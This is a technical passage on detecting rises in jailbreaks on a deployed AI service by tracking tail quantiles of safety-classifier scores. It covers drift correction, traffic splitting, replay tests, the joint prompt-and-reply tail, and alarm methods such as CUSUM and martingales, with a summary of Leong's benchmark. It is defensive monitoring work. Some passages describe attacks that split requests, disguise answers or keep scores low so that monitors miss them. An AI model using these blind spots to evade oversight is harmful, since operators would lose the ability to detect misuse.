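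The right quantile level to track depends on the harmful share, which may change from month to month. The 0.9995 quantile enters the harmful cluster once the harmful share reaches about 0.05%, and the 0.999 quantile does so at about 0.11%. Williams and colleagues found that rates also differ widely between categories of misbehavior, so no single level would suit all of them. A sensible starting point is a tail three to ten times as wide as the estimated share of high-scoring harmful conversations, with a second tracker at a higher quantile.

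Smaller services have fewer useful quantiles to choose from. With 10,000 conversations a day, random variation is ten times as large at every quantile level, and even at the 0.9995 quantile, it takes more than a week of scores to distinguish a doubling of the jailbreak rate from chance.

### Comparing two quantiles

Suppose the harmful share stays the same but harmless scores stretch by 5%, so that a score of 4 becomes 4.2 and a score of 8 becomes 8.4. The 0.999 quantile rises by 0.35, more than it does when the harmful share doubles. An operator who tracks only this quantile can't tell whether harmless scores have stretched or the harmful share has grown.

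The 0.99 quantile helps distinguish the two changes because it rises by 0.23 after the stretch but by only 0.016 after the doubling. A stretch moves each quantile in proportion to its value, so it moves the 0.999 quantile 7.08/4.62 = 1.53 times as far as the 0.99 quantile. The operator can therefore subtract 1.53 times the rise in the 0.99 quantile from the rise in the 0.999 quantile to find the part that a stretch can't explain.

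| Change in the invented service | Rise in 0.99 quantile | Rise in 0.999 quantile | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful share doubles | 0.016 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Harmless scores stretch by 5% | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Both at once | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| All harmless scores rise by 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| 160 more harmless conversations a day score above 9 | 0.016 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The correction costs almost nothing in precision. Chance moves the remainder by about 0.04 a day, the same as the 0.999 quantile alone.

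The method assumes that harmless drift stretches the distribution of harmless scores. If all harmless scores instead rise by 0.2, the remainder falls by 0.11, which hides more than half the effect of a simultaneous doubling of the jailbreak rate. If they all fall by 0.2, the remainder rises by 0.11, which looks like an increase in harm.

Economists are familiar with the difference between the two kinds of drift. *Unconditional Effects of General Policy Interventions* (Martínez-Iriarte, Montes-Rojas and Sun, 2022) estimates how wages respond to changes in schooling. Giving everyone more schooling raised all wage quantiles by similar amounts. Changing the spread of schooling had very different effects at different quantiles, sometimes large enough to outweigh the effect of the added schooling.

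With a third quantile, the operator can account for both kinds of drift. The operator can work out how much harmless scores have shifted and stretched from the movements of the 0.9 and 0.99 quantiles, then use these two numbers to predict the movement of the 0.999 quantile. In the invented service, doubling the harmful share raises the 0.999 quantile by 0.18 more than predicted, and chance still moves this difference by only about 0.04. Real drift may be neither a shift nor a stretch, so the operator should first test the prediction on past data from periods with no known change in harm.

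The last row of the table is a harder case. Suppose a university starts a course in network security, and its students have 160 harmless conversations a day that score above 9. Every quantile below 9 then moves exactly as it would if the harmful share had doubled. Comparing these quantiles can't distinguish the two cases, because the classifier gives the students and the attackers the same scores.

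### Estimating the harmful share from scores alone

More elaborate statistical methods have the same limit. Mixture proportion estimation is the task of finding how much of a mixed sample comes from each of two groups, given examples of only one. An operator is in roughly this position, because a labeled random sample shows how harmless conversations score but contains hardly any harmful ones. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) explains that the task has no unique answer without a further assumption, because part of the known group could always belong to the unknown one. For example, an operator would see the same scores if some of the conversations with ordinary scores were harmful.

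The standard assumption, irreducibility, is that no part of the unknown group is distributed like the known group. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) explains that, under this assumption, the known group's share is the lowest ratio, across all scores, of the mixture's density to the known group's density. In the invented service, the lowest ratio is 0.99984, which puts the harmful share at 0.016%. The true share is 0.02%. The estimate is too low because a fifth of harmful conversations have the same score distribution as harmless ones, which violates irreducibility.

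Drift in the harmless scores distorts the estimate far more. If harmless scores stretch by 5% and the operator still uses the old harmless distribution, the lowest ratio drops to 0.952 and the method estimates a harmful share of 4.8%, about 240 times the true value. A mismatch anywhere in the distribution can distort this estimate, while a tail quantile is at least unaffected by changes among low scores.

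A second family of methods uses labeled examples of both groups from an earlier period to estimate the current share of each. These methods assume label shift, another name for prior shift, in which only the share of each group changes. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports more accurate estimates than the standard algorithm on two collections of small images. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu, 2025) develops a version for streams and proves that faster convergence reduces accuracy, a tradeoff much like the one in choosing a tracker's step size. Both papers tested their methods on images, so the results don't show how well the methods would work on safety scores.

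*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) starts from the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a given score occurs among harmful conversations than among harmless ones. This ratio doesn't depend on what share of conversations are harmful, so it remains valid when that share changes. The method labels the conversations it is confident about, estimates the current harmful share from these labels and adjusts its threshold to match.

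Such confident labels would be hard to get in the invented service. A harmful conversation is about 6,500 times as likely as a harmless one to score above 9, but harmless conversations are 5,000 times as common, so only 57% of the conversations above 9 are harmful. An algorithm that labeled all of them harmful would make many mistakes. *Class-Conditioned Gaussian Mixture Modeling for Imbalanced Time Series Quantification* (2026) describes a similar problem in medical time series, where methods that rely on well-calibrated scores easily miss rare events.

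Most of these methods have also had little testing under the kinds of drift that worry operators. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) found no earlier discussion of using them to monitor online content, and reports that researchers have tested them mostly on changes in each group's share and much less on changes within the groups.

### Splitting the traffic

The scores alone can't show what caused the change, so the operator needs other information about the conversations. The product a conversation came from, its language and the age of the account are the easiest to get because they are already in the operator's records. With a separate tracker for each group of conversations defined this way, the operator can see where a change is happening.

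Tracking each product's quantile separately makes a concentrated increase much easier to see. Suppose one product has a tenth of the invented service's traffic and all 200 additional harmful conversations a day occur there. That product's 0.999 quantile rises from 7.08 to about 9.6, and the other products' quantiles don't move. The quantile for the whole service rises by 0.21. If the same increase is spread evenly over ten products, each product's quantile also rises by 0.21, but chance alone moves it by 0.12 a day. The operator would see that increase more clearly in the combined traffic, where the quantile moves less by chance.

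The pattern across groups also gives a clue to the cause. A new version of the classifier will probably move the tail quantile in every group, whereas a jailbreak that spreads on a Spanish-language forum should first appear in Spanish-language traffic. The pattern can't settle the cause, because harmless changes can be just as local. The network security course and a group of attackers would both appear as a rise among new accounts in one language.

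Separate trackers also reveal changes in the mix of traffic. Suppose harmless conversations in a coding product score 1 higher than elsewhere, and the product grows from 10% to 20% of traffic. The 0.999 quantile of scores across the whole service then rises by 0.14, although nothing has changed within any product. The operator can remove this effect by giving each product a fixed weight when combining the scores.

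*Inference on two component mixtures under tail restrictions* (2021) shows that groups can help with estimation too. The method requires that groups differ only in their share of harmful conversations, with harmful and harmless conversations each having the same score distribution in every group. If harmless conversations also become negligible at high enough scores, the ratio of two groups' tail probabilities approaches the ratio of their harmful shares as the score rises. An operator could then learn, for example, that new accounts have three times the harmful share of old ones. But harmless conversations from new accounts probably also score differently from those of old ones, which would violate the method's requirements.

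Grouping by type of harm can reveal changes that an overall measure misses. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for toxic online comments that tracks five things separately: the general wording of comments, attacks on people's identity, the classifier's uncertainty, its average toxicity score, and the share of all comments that are toxic but missed by the classifier. Any one of them can trigger an update of the classifier. In the experiments, the monitors aimed at specific harms detected changes that the monitor of general wording did not. The last measure needs labels, which were available in the experiments. For live use, the paper suggests substitutes such as delayed reviews or disagreement between models.

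### Replaying fixed conversations

An operator can rule out its own systems as the cause by running the same set of test prompts every day. *Provider-Side Safety Drift*, a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, recommends this to companies that rent a model from a provider, using fifty to a few hundred borderline prompts. Because the prompts never change, any lasting movement in the results must come from the provider's systems. The post argues that a fixed model name doesn't guarantee fixed behavior, because the provider may adjust the classifiers and safety thresholds around the model without renaming it. The post gives no data on how often this happens.

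For a tail monitor, the developers should compare safety scores. The set should consist mainly of conversations that scored close to the tracked quantile, because a classifier update can change high scores without changing typical ones. It should include both harmful and harmless conversations, since an update can raise the scores of one group and lower those of the other. The developers must also keep the set out of the classifier's training data, or the classifier's scores on the set will improve in ways that its scores on live traffic don't.

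If the operator stores both the prompt and the reply and scores them again, a separate classifier should give the same score every time, so any difference beyond rounding shows that the classifier has changed. If the operator stores only the prompt and the model writes a new reply, the score also depends on the model, and each prompt needs several runs because replies vary by chance. A probe's score can change even on stored text if the operator has updated the main model.

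When an update is planned, the operator can run an even better test by scoring one day's traffic with both the old and the new classifier and comparing the two 0.999 quantiles. Both classifiers score the same traffic, so the difference is due entirely to the update, and the operator can subtract it from the chart.

The replay has to run on the same system as live traffic. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies to stored conversations and predicted that it would misuse its browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns. The rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of their largest errors, including this one, to differences between the replay system and the live one rather than to changes in what users wrote.

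If the test scores stay the same while the tail moves, the traffic must have changed, but the operator still doesn't know whether the change is harmful.

### Examining the exceedances

The most direct way to find out why the quantile moved is to read some of the conversations above it. In the invented service, 16% of them are harmful at first. This rises to 32% if the harmful share doubles, but stays at 16% if harmless scores stretch by 5%. In a random sample of 200 of these conversations, reviewers would find about 64 harmful ones after the doubling and 32 after the stretch, a difference nearly four times as large as chance would typically produce. Reviewing the sample takes ten hours at three minutes per conversation.

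As with flagged conversations, the review also gives an estimate that harmless drift can't distort. If 32% of exceedances are harmful, harmful conversations above the quantile make up 0.032% of traffic. The operator can use the tracker to decide when a review is worthwhile, then measure the change with the review. Reviewers would also recognize the network security students, at least if the students' purpose is clear from the conversation.

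Software may be able to do part of this work by comparing the content of conversations. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem in hospitals, where a new scanner can change a classifier's outputs much as a rise in disease does. Its method first estimates the new disease rate from the classifier's outputs. It then resamples the old images to match that rate and compares them with the new images, using features from a network trained without disease labels. If the two sets look alike, the disease rate explains the change in outputs. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed, and a further comparison of the classifier's outputs shows whether the disease rate has changed as well.

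With 1,000 new images, the method correctly identified 95% of changes in the disease rate and 85% of cases where both the disease rate and the images had changed. The classifier's outputs alone were a poor guide to changes in the images. With chest X-rays, they detected fewer than 5% of shifts in the proportion of women.

Nobody appears to have tried this on safety scores. It would probably fail if applied to all traffic, because a change in 0.02% of conversations hardly affects the average features. Among the exceedances, however, the harmful share would go from 16% to 32%, and a busy service has a thousand exceedances a day. The method would still have trouble if the new harmful conversations differed from the old ones, as they would after someone discovered a new jailbreak. Its result would then reflect the change in content as well as any change in the harmful share.

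### Attempts and successes

Even a confirmed increase in harmful conversations may not mean more jailbreaks, because the harmful share π includes attempts that the model refused. Prompt scores mainly reflect attempts, while reply scores track successes more closely because a refusal usually contains nothing harmful. Comparing the two tails therefore helps distinguish a rise in attempts from a rise in successful jailbreaks.

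| Tail of prompt scores | Tail of reply scores | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Stays the same | More attempts that the model refuses, or more harmless questions on sensitive subjects |
| Stays the same | Rises | The model refuses less often, or attackers hide the request in an innocent-looking prompt |
| Rises | Rises | More attempts, some of them successful, or a new harmless use in a sensitive field |

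Successful jailbreaks are rarer than attempts, so they are harder to detect from a quantile. Suppose the model in the invented service complies with 16 of the 160 high-scoring attempts a day, and a new version complies with 32. The prompt scores don't change. If reply scores have the same exponential tail as prompt scores, the 0.999 quantile of reply scores rises by 0.016, about half as much as it typically moves by chance from day to day.

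The joint tail, meaning the conversations that exceed the 0.999 quantile on both the prompt score and the reply score, can give a much clearer signal. If the two scores are unrelated for harmless conversations, only about one harmless conversation a day falls in the joint tail by chance. The daily count then goes from 17 to 33, with random variation of about 4. In practice the scores are surely related, because a harmless chemistry question tends to get a reply about chemistry. If one in ten harmless conversations with a high prompt score also has a high reply score, the count goes from 100 to 116, with random variation of about 10. An operator therefore has to measure the normal size of the joint tail before interpreting a change.

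The classifier's design can make it hard to tell attempted jailbreaks from successful ones. The exchange classifier of Cunningham and colleagues scores the prompt and then rescores the conversation as the model writes its reply. If the operator keeps only the highest score, a refused attempt and a successful one may look the same. The operator can avoid this by storing the prompt score separately from the highest score during the reply. Blocking causes a related problem, because a conversation stopped at the prompt never gets a reply score. If the operator starts blocking more prompts, the tail of reply scores may fall even if attackers are just as active.

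A high reply score also doesn't show that the attacker got useful help. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions with two jailbreaks that break up the request and disguise the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. Attacks that keep both scores low don't appear in either tail.

The number of successful jailbreaks is the number of attempts times the chance that the model complies. Recent work on rare events in language models concentrates on the second factor, which is often too small to measure by simply repeating the attempt. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such events still matter because heavily used models will produce outputs that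 never occurred during development.

One solution is importance sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes how to alter a model's activations so that it complies more readily, sample its replies, and weight each reply by how likely the original model was to write it. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. Repeatedly sampling the original model would take about 100,000 samples to produce ten harmful replies. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts from a fixed reference distribution cause a model to use extreme amounts of computing resources. It applies its method to two frontier models and ten open-weight ones.

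These methods hold the prompts fixed, so they can't detect a change among users, but this makes them useful alongside a tail monitor. An operator could repeat the estimate on the same harmful prompts after each model update. If the chance of compliance has stayed the same while the joint tail has grown, the more likely causes are more attempts, a new jailbreak that the fixed prompts don't include, or new harmless traffic.

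## When should a movement raise an alarm?

An alarm should depend on how far the tracked quantile has moved from a reference, or on how many conversations score above a fixed threshold. The number of conversations that score above the tracked quantile is no use, because the tracker adjusts until that number returns to normal. In the hypothetical service, a good monitor can detect a doubling of the harmful share in about six hours while raising at most about one false alarm a year. That result assumes that conversations are independent and that harmless traffic doesn't drift. Nobody appears to have published a test of a tail quantile as an alarm on real safety scores, so the evidence comes from calculation and from tests of related monitors.

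### Exceedances of the tracker hide lasting changes

The constant-step tracker has a guarantee that requires no assumption about how traffic behaves. It comes from online conformal prediction, a field that uses the same tracker to put margins of error around a model's predictions. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that if all scores lie between 0 and B, the share of T conversations that score above the tracker differs from 1 − τ by at most

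(B + η)/(ηT).

The proof is short. An exceedance raises the tracker by ητ, and any other conversation lowers it by η(1 − τ). If K of the T conversations are exceedances, the tracker moves by η(K − (1 − τ)T) in total, so

K/T − (1 − τ) = (θ_end − θ_start)/(ηT).

The tracker falls whenever it is above B, because no score exceeds it, and rises whenever it is below 0, because every score does. Its net movement is therefore at most B + η, which gives the bound.

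With η = 0.02 and scores of at most 20, the bound for a month of the invented service's traffic is 0.000033, so between 0.097% and 0.103% of that month's conversations will score above the tracker, whether the harmful share doubles or falls to zero.

Suppose it doubles, which raises the 0.999 quantile by 0.21. By the formula, the tracker needs only 0.21/0.02, or about 11, extra exceedances to rise by the same amount. After that, the number of exceedances returns to a thousand a day. A fixed threshold at the old quantile, 7.08, would flag 160 more conversations every day, or 4,800 more in a month. An operator who wants to know whether the tail has changed must therefore look at the tracker's position. Similarly, if the operator retunes a blocking threshold every week to keep the flag rate constant, the flag rate is almost no evidence about harm.

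The guarantee doesn't show that the tracker is accurate, either. *Adaptive Conformal Inference by Betting* (Podkopaev, Xu and Lee, 2024) points out that a useless method can satisfy it. For example, a threshold has the right share of exceedances if it sits below every score for one conversation in a thousand, chosen at random, and above every score the rest of the time. *Online selective conformal inference* (Humbert, Gazin and colleagues, 2025) warns that a correct average can hide periods when the error rate is much too high or too low. Low pinball loss can't replace the guarantee. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) explains that the right share of exceedances follows from the tracker's limited range, and that a threshold can have low total loss and still have the wrong share when an adversary chooses the stream.

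The guarantee requires a limit on scores. Podkopaev, Xu and Lee note that without one, an adversary could always place the next score above the threshold, so every conversation would be an exceedance. Log-odds have no natural maximum, so an operator who wants the guarantee has to cap them.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that a constant-step tracker eventually reaches both ends of its range, even if the score distribution never changes. With a small step size, this would take far longer than any service will exist. Shrinking the steps over time prevents it but makes the tracker slow to respond. Humbert and colleagues recommend steps proportional to t^(−3/4), which shrink to about 1/30,000 of their original size after a million updates.

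### What to compare the tracker with

A frozen reference is the quantile of a fixed past period, such as the month after the last classifier update. A rolling reference is the quantile of a recent period, such as the previous seven days. An operator who doesn't want to store scores can get a similar effect by comparing a fast tracker with a slow one. The table shows how each comparison responds when the harmful share in the invented service doubles, either at once or over ten weeks.

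| Comparison | Sudden doubling | Gradual doubling | Typical chance movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's quantile with a frozen month | 0.21, and stays there | Grows to 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Today's quantile with the previous seven days | 0.21 on the first day, 0 after a week | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Tracker with η = 0.002 and tracker with η = 0.0002 | Peaks at 0.14 after about two days, 0.01 after three weeks | 0.02 | 0.03 |

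Only the comparison with the frozen reference detects the gradual doubling. The quantile rises by about 0.003 a day. The rolling comparison uses the previous seven days, which are on average four days old, so it shows a difference of 0.012, well within chance variation. The two trackers also miss the change, because both follow it and the slow one is only about five days further behind.

A frozen reference has the opposite weakness, because harmless drift also accumulates in the comparison. If new uses raise harmless scores by 0.02 a month, the difference after ten months looks like a doubling of the harmful share. The operator then has to renew the reference, but each renewal also adds any increase in harm since the last one to the baseline. It is safer to renew only after reviewers have read a sample of exceedances and found no more harm than before. Leong used frozen references in experiments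 but recommends rolling ones for long deployments. An operator can easily run both, using the rolling reference to detect sudden changes and the frozen one to detect slow growth.

The reference should also cover much more traffic than the period it is compared with. If an operator compares today with one earlier day, chance moves the difference by 0.053, and a doubling is only 4.0 times that size. If the reference is a month, a doubling is 5.5 times the size of the chance movement.

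### How to state a false alarm rate

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it runs. An operator who runs it daily has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a month, if the days are independent. A continuous monitor therefore needs a false alarm rate set for a whole period rather than for each test.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes two ways to specify a limit on false alarms. The stricter one limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. The other specifies the average time until a false alarm, called the average run length, and suits an operator who expects some false alarms and wants to plan for them. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2023) argues that users need this control over false alarms because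 somebody has to respond to every alarm. For a tail monitor, the response might be reading 200 exceedances, which takes about ten hours.

### Counts above a fixed score

The simplest alarm counts the conversations that score above a fixed threshold each day. In the invented service, 283 conversations a day score above 9, and that count typically varies by 17 by chance. An operator who sets the alarm at 335 should get a false alarm about once in two years. If the harmful share doubles, the average count rises to 443, so the alarm is practically certain to go off on the first full day.

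The next table compares this count with other summaries of a single day, before and after the doubling.

| Summary of one day | Before | After | Chance movement | Rise divided by chance movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations above 9 | 283 | 443 | 17 | 9.5 |
| 0.999 quantile | 7.08 | 7.29 | 0.038 | 5.6 |
| Conversations above 7.08 | 1,000 | 1,160 | 32 | 5.1 |
| Mean score | 1.0014 | 1.0029 | 0.001 | 1.4 |

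The daily quantile and the count above 7.08 contain nearly the same information, since the 0.999 quantile of a million scores exceeds 7.08 when more than a thousand scores do. The count above 9 works better because its higher threshold excludes more harmless conversations. Only 123 of them score above 9 each day, compared with 840 above 7.08, so there is less noise for the same 160 additional harmful conversations.

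This advantage depends on knowing where harmful conversations score. If the conversations from a new jailbreak scored between 7.5 and 9, the count above 9 wouldn't change, but the 0.999 quantile would rise by 0.21. An operator can guard against this by keeping counts above several scores, such as 7, 8 and 9.

False alarms are more common when related conversations arrive in groups. If the 160 harmful conversations arrive in groups of four, chance moves the daily count by 28 instead of 17, and an alarm set at 335 gives a false alarm about once a month. The operator should therefore set the alarm threshold from the variation in past counts rather than from a formula that assumes conversations are independent.

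### CUSUM and EWMA

A daily count discards the evidence from earlier days. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps it. At each step, the monitor adds the new count minus an allowance, and resets the sum to zero if it becomes negative:

new sum = max(0, old sum + count − allowance).

It raises an alarm when the sum reaches a limit h. The allowance should lie between the normal count and the count the operator wants to detect. In the invented service, an average of 11.8 conversations an hour score above 9, and 18.5 do after the harmful share doubles, so 15 is a suitable allowance. The table shows a possible run with h = 20, in which the share doubles after the first hour.

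| Hour | Conversations above 9 | Count minus 15 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 17 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 19 | +4 | 6 |
| 4 | 14 | −1 | 5 |
| 5 | 21 | +6 | 11 |
| 6 | 18 | +3 | 14 |
| 7 | 22 | +7 | 21, alarm |

None of these hourly counts is remarkable by itself. Hourly counts typically vary by about 3.4 by chance, so even the 22 is only three times that amount above normal, and the other counts are well below that. But the sum, which the allowance kept bringing back to zero before the change, grows by an average of 3.5 an hour afterward, so the alarm takes about six hours.

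If the counts are independent, the average time to a false alarm is at least e^(0.46h) hours. For a limit of h = 20, this is more than a year. Lowering the limit to 14 would cut the detection delay to about four hours, but the guaranteed average time to a false alarm would fall to less than a month. Raising it to 30 would make false alarms about a hundred times rarer and add only three hours to the delay. The higher limit is useful for an operator who runs many monitors, because a hundred monitors with one false alarm a year each would produce about two a week.

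Real traffic volume varies by hour, so an operator should compare fixed-size batches of, say, 40,000 conversations instead of hours. Otherwise a busy afternoon looks like an increase in harm.

EWMA, the exponentially weighted moving average, gradually forgets old counts instead of resetting:

new average = (1 − λ) · old average + λ · count.

With a small λ, EWMA averages over a longer period, which makes small changes easier to detect but delays the alarm. Its false alarm rate has no equally simple formula, so operators usually set the alarm limit by simulation or from past data.

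Near the quantile, the tracker behaves like an EWMA with λ = ηf, where λ is the share of its error that each conversation removes. An alarm on the difference between the tracker and a frozen reference is therefore close to an EWMA alarm on exceedances of the reference. In the invented service, a tracker with η = 0.002 and an alarm line 0.13 above the reference would give a false alarm roughly once a year and detect a doubling after about 15 hours. CUSUM on the count above 9 would detect it after six hours, mostly because its threshold is better placed.

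### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

A single Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test at the 5% level, comparing n recent scores with an exactly known reference, raises an alarm when the largest gap between the two distribution functions exceeds about 1.36/√n. For one day of the invented service's traffic, this limit is 0.00136, but doubling the harmful share creates a gap of only 0.00016. The limit falls to the size of that gap only with about 72 million conversations, or 72 days of traffic.

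The KS test is so weak in the tail because it uses one limit for all scores. Chance moves a day's distribution function by about 0.0005 at the median but only 0.00003 at the 0.999 quantile, so a gap of 0.00016 at that quantile is strong evidence of a change. The test misses this gap because its limit has to allow for ordinary variation at the median, where the variation is largest. However, the KS test can detect changes that a tail monitor misses, such as a large shift among low scores.

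The usual limit controls false alarms for a single test on one sample. A sliding window produces a long series of overlapping tests, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each test. Leong therefore ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest gap in each, and set the limit at the 97th percentile of these 50 values. This limit controls false alarms only for streams of about the same length and composition.

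### Betting against an unchanged stream

Betting martingales can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The method Angelopoulos and colleagues describe gives each new score a p-value equal to the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, and there are no ties, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

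The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and multiplies it by f(p) after each conversation. The function f must not increase with p, and its average over p from 0 to 1 must be at most 1. Low p-values then raise the wealth, but its expected value does not grow while the stream stays exchangeable. Ville's inequality bounds the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α in such a stream to at most α. An operator who raises an alarm at a wealth of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

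The time needed to detect a change depends heavily on f. Angelopoulos and colleagues use f(p) = (1 − λp)/(1 − λ/2) as a simple illustration, where λ here sets the size of the bet. This is a bet on a general rise in scores, and even with the best λ it would need about 120 million conversations to detect a doubling in the invented service. A better bet multiplies the wealth by 1.16 when a score ranks in the top thousandth, and by about 0.99984 otherwise. After the doubling, the logarithm of the wealth would grow by about 12 a day, so wealth starting at 1 would reach 100 in about nine hours, provided the history is long enough that the new scores hardly change the ranking.

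But while nothing changes, the bet loses about as fast as it gains after a change, so after a quiet week it would take about another week to recover its losses. Podkopaev and Ramdas address this by starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. This gives the operator a minimum average run length instead of a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. CUSUM works in much the same way, because its sum is the largest total over all possible starting times.

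The guarantee also depends on comparing each score with all earlier ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that p-values become dependent if a monitor keeps comparing new scores with the same fixed set. If that set has too few high scores, every later high score looks more unusual than it is. A set of 500 scores has a 61% chance of containing none above the true 0.999 quantile.

Leong tested a martingale with a frozen reference of 500 scores. It raised false alarms on at most 1% of harmless test streams without separate tuning for each classifier. But Leong drew those streams from the same 500 scores and presents this rate as an observation, not a guarantee. The martingale was much less sensitive for some classifiers. When a fifth of the prompts to Llama Guard came from the changed set, the martingale detected the change in 13% of streams, compared with 97% for the KS test.

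Real traffic is never quite exchangeable, because it has daily cycles and users send related messages. A martingale may therefore correctly detect a change in the stream when nothing harmful has happened. Leong describes WATCH (Prinster and colleagues, 2025), a framework that addresses part of this problem. It uses weighted martingales to detect change points and adapts to covariate shift as it runs.

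### Leong's benchmark

Leong ran the most detailed test of shift monitors on safety classifiers. It covered fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, which have 86 million parameters each, and the much larger Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 prompts of one of five types: paraphrased harmful prompts, harmful prompts in Singlish, harmful passages inside long texts, real jailbreaks from public collections, and harmful prompts with machine-optimised suffixes. Leong tested each combination of classifier and prompt type with 20 random seeds and with windows of 100 and 200 scores, for a total of 800 runs.

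Leong counted a detection only if the KS monitor raised its alarm after the switch and raised none on a matching harmless stream. It met this standard in 694 runs (86.8%). The other 106 runs failed because of false alarms, either before the switch or on the harmless stream, and the monitor missed no changes. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts.

The delay depended on both the classifier and the change. Llama Guard's scores revealed the switch to Singlish after 94 prompts and the optimised suffixes after 28. DeBERTa's scores revealed the same changes after 32 and 37 prompts, respectively. An operator who runs several classifiers therefore can't assume that one classifier's limit or expected delay will suit the others.

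These delays were short mostly because the change was drastic. After the switch, every prompt came from the new set, and most of those prompts were harmful. By contrast, a doubling in the invented service changes one conversation in 5,000. Leong also introduced the changes at a chosen moment, even in the streams of real jailbreaks, so none of the tests followed live traffic as it changed over time. Because the experiment cut all texts to 1,000 characters, two thirds of the long texts contained only harmless padding when the classifiers scored them, and the monitors detected that padding rather than the attack.

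False alarms were also more common than an operator could tolerate. Depending on the classifier, between 2.0% and 9.5% of the harmless 500-prompt streams set off an alarm. The invented service handles 500 conversations in 43 seconds, so at those rates it would have between 40 and 190 false alarms a day.

A separate simulation, which mixes in a steady share of changed prompts, resembles real attacks more closely. The table shows the smallest share that each monitor detected in at least 80% of streams, and the average detection delay.

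| Monitor | Smallest detectable share | Delay at that share | Delay at a share of 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS, window of 100 | 20% | 365 prompts | 1,421 prompts |
| CUSUM | 4% | 931 prompts | 88 prompts |
| EWMA | 4% | 917 prompts | 97 prompts |

At a share of 12%, the KS monitor detected the change in only 55% of the streams. CUSUM and EWMA do better because they accumulate weak evidence over hundreds of prompts, while the KS monitor uses only the latest hundred. But the simulation drew its scores from a simplified bell curve modelled on one classifier, and the monitors started at the exact moment of the change. Their false alarm rates also differed, at 8% for KS, 6% for CUSUM and 4% for EWMA.

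Even 4% is 200 times the increase in the invented service. If the delay grows with the inverse square of the share, as it does for a well-tuned CUSUM on average scores, the delay of 931 prompts at 4% would grow to about 37 million prompts in that service. CUSUM is fast enough to be useful in that service only when it counts high scores and ignores the rest.

The size of the reference mattered as much as the choice of monitor. In an earlier version, Leong reported that a betting test was better than KS at detecting weak changes, but the KS monitor had a reference of only 100 scores, while the betting test used the average of 500. With 30% of prompts changed, KS detected the change in 4 of 10 streams with the smaller reference and in all 10 with the larger one. With the larger reference, KS was also faster than the betting test, and Leong withdrew the claim.

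The most serious practical problem was that mixed harmless traffic raised the KS monitor's false alarm rate to 23.4%. The rate fell to 2.6% after Leong recalibrated the limit on that mixture. Live traffic could cause more false alarms, because Leong first removed every prompt that scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing. CUSUM's false alarm rate was close to 100% in one run of the experiment and 6.6% in another, and Leong couldn't reconcile the two results. Operators should therefore test any of these monitors on weeks of their own past traffic before relying on its stated false alarm rate.

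### Alarms for harmful changes only

All of these monitors also respond to harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead monitor a model's error rate, using labels that may arrive late or cover only some cases. Their method calculates an upper limit on the error rate in the reference data and a lower limit on the average error rate since deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. If the error rate never rises by more than that tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm stays below a preset level, however the traffic drifts.

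The average since deployment responds slowly to late changes. If the share of harmful conversations doubles after 100 stable days, the average will take another 100 days to rise by half, even with perfect labels for every conversation. Restarting the test regularly, as is done with martingales, avoids this delay.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the labels with a second model that estimates the first model's errors. Its monitor tracks the share of cases whose estimated error exceeds a fixed quantile, which makes it the closest published method to a tail monitor. The second model only has to rank cases roughly. In tests on four tabular datasets, including house prices and bike rentals, its estimates explained less than 30% of the variation in errors. The monitor still caught between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases, and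 usually less than a quarter of the cases it flagged were false positives.

The false alarm guarantee requires that cases with low error but a high estimate don't become more common. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this condition in their data. For a safety classifier, the condition is that harmless conversations with high scores don't become more common. The network security course would violate this condition immediately, so without labels the method can't distinguish the students from attackers any better than tracking a quantile would.

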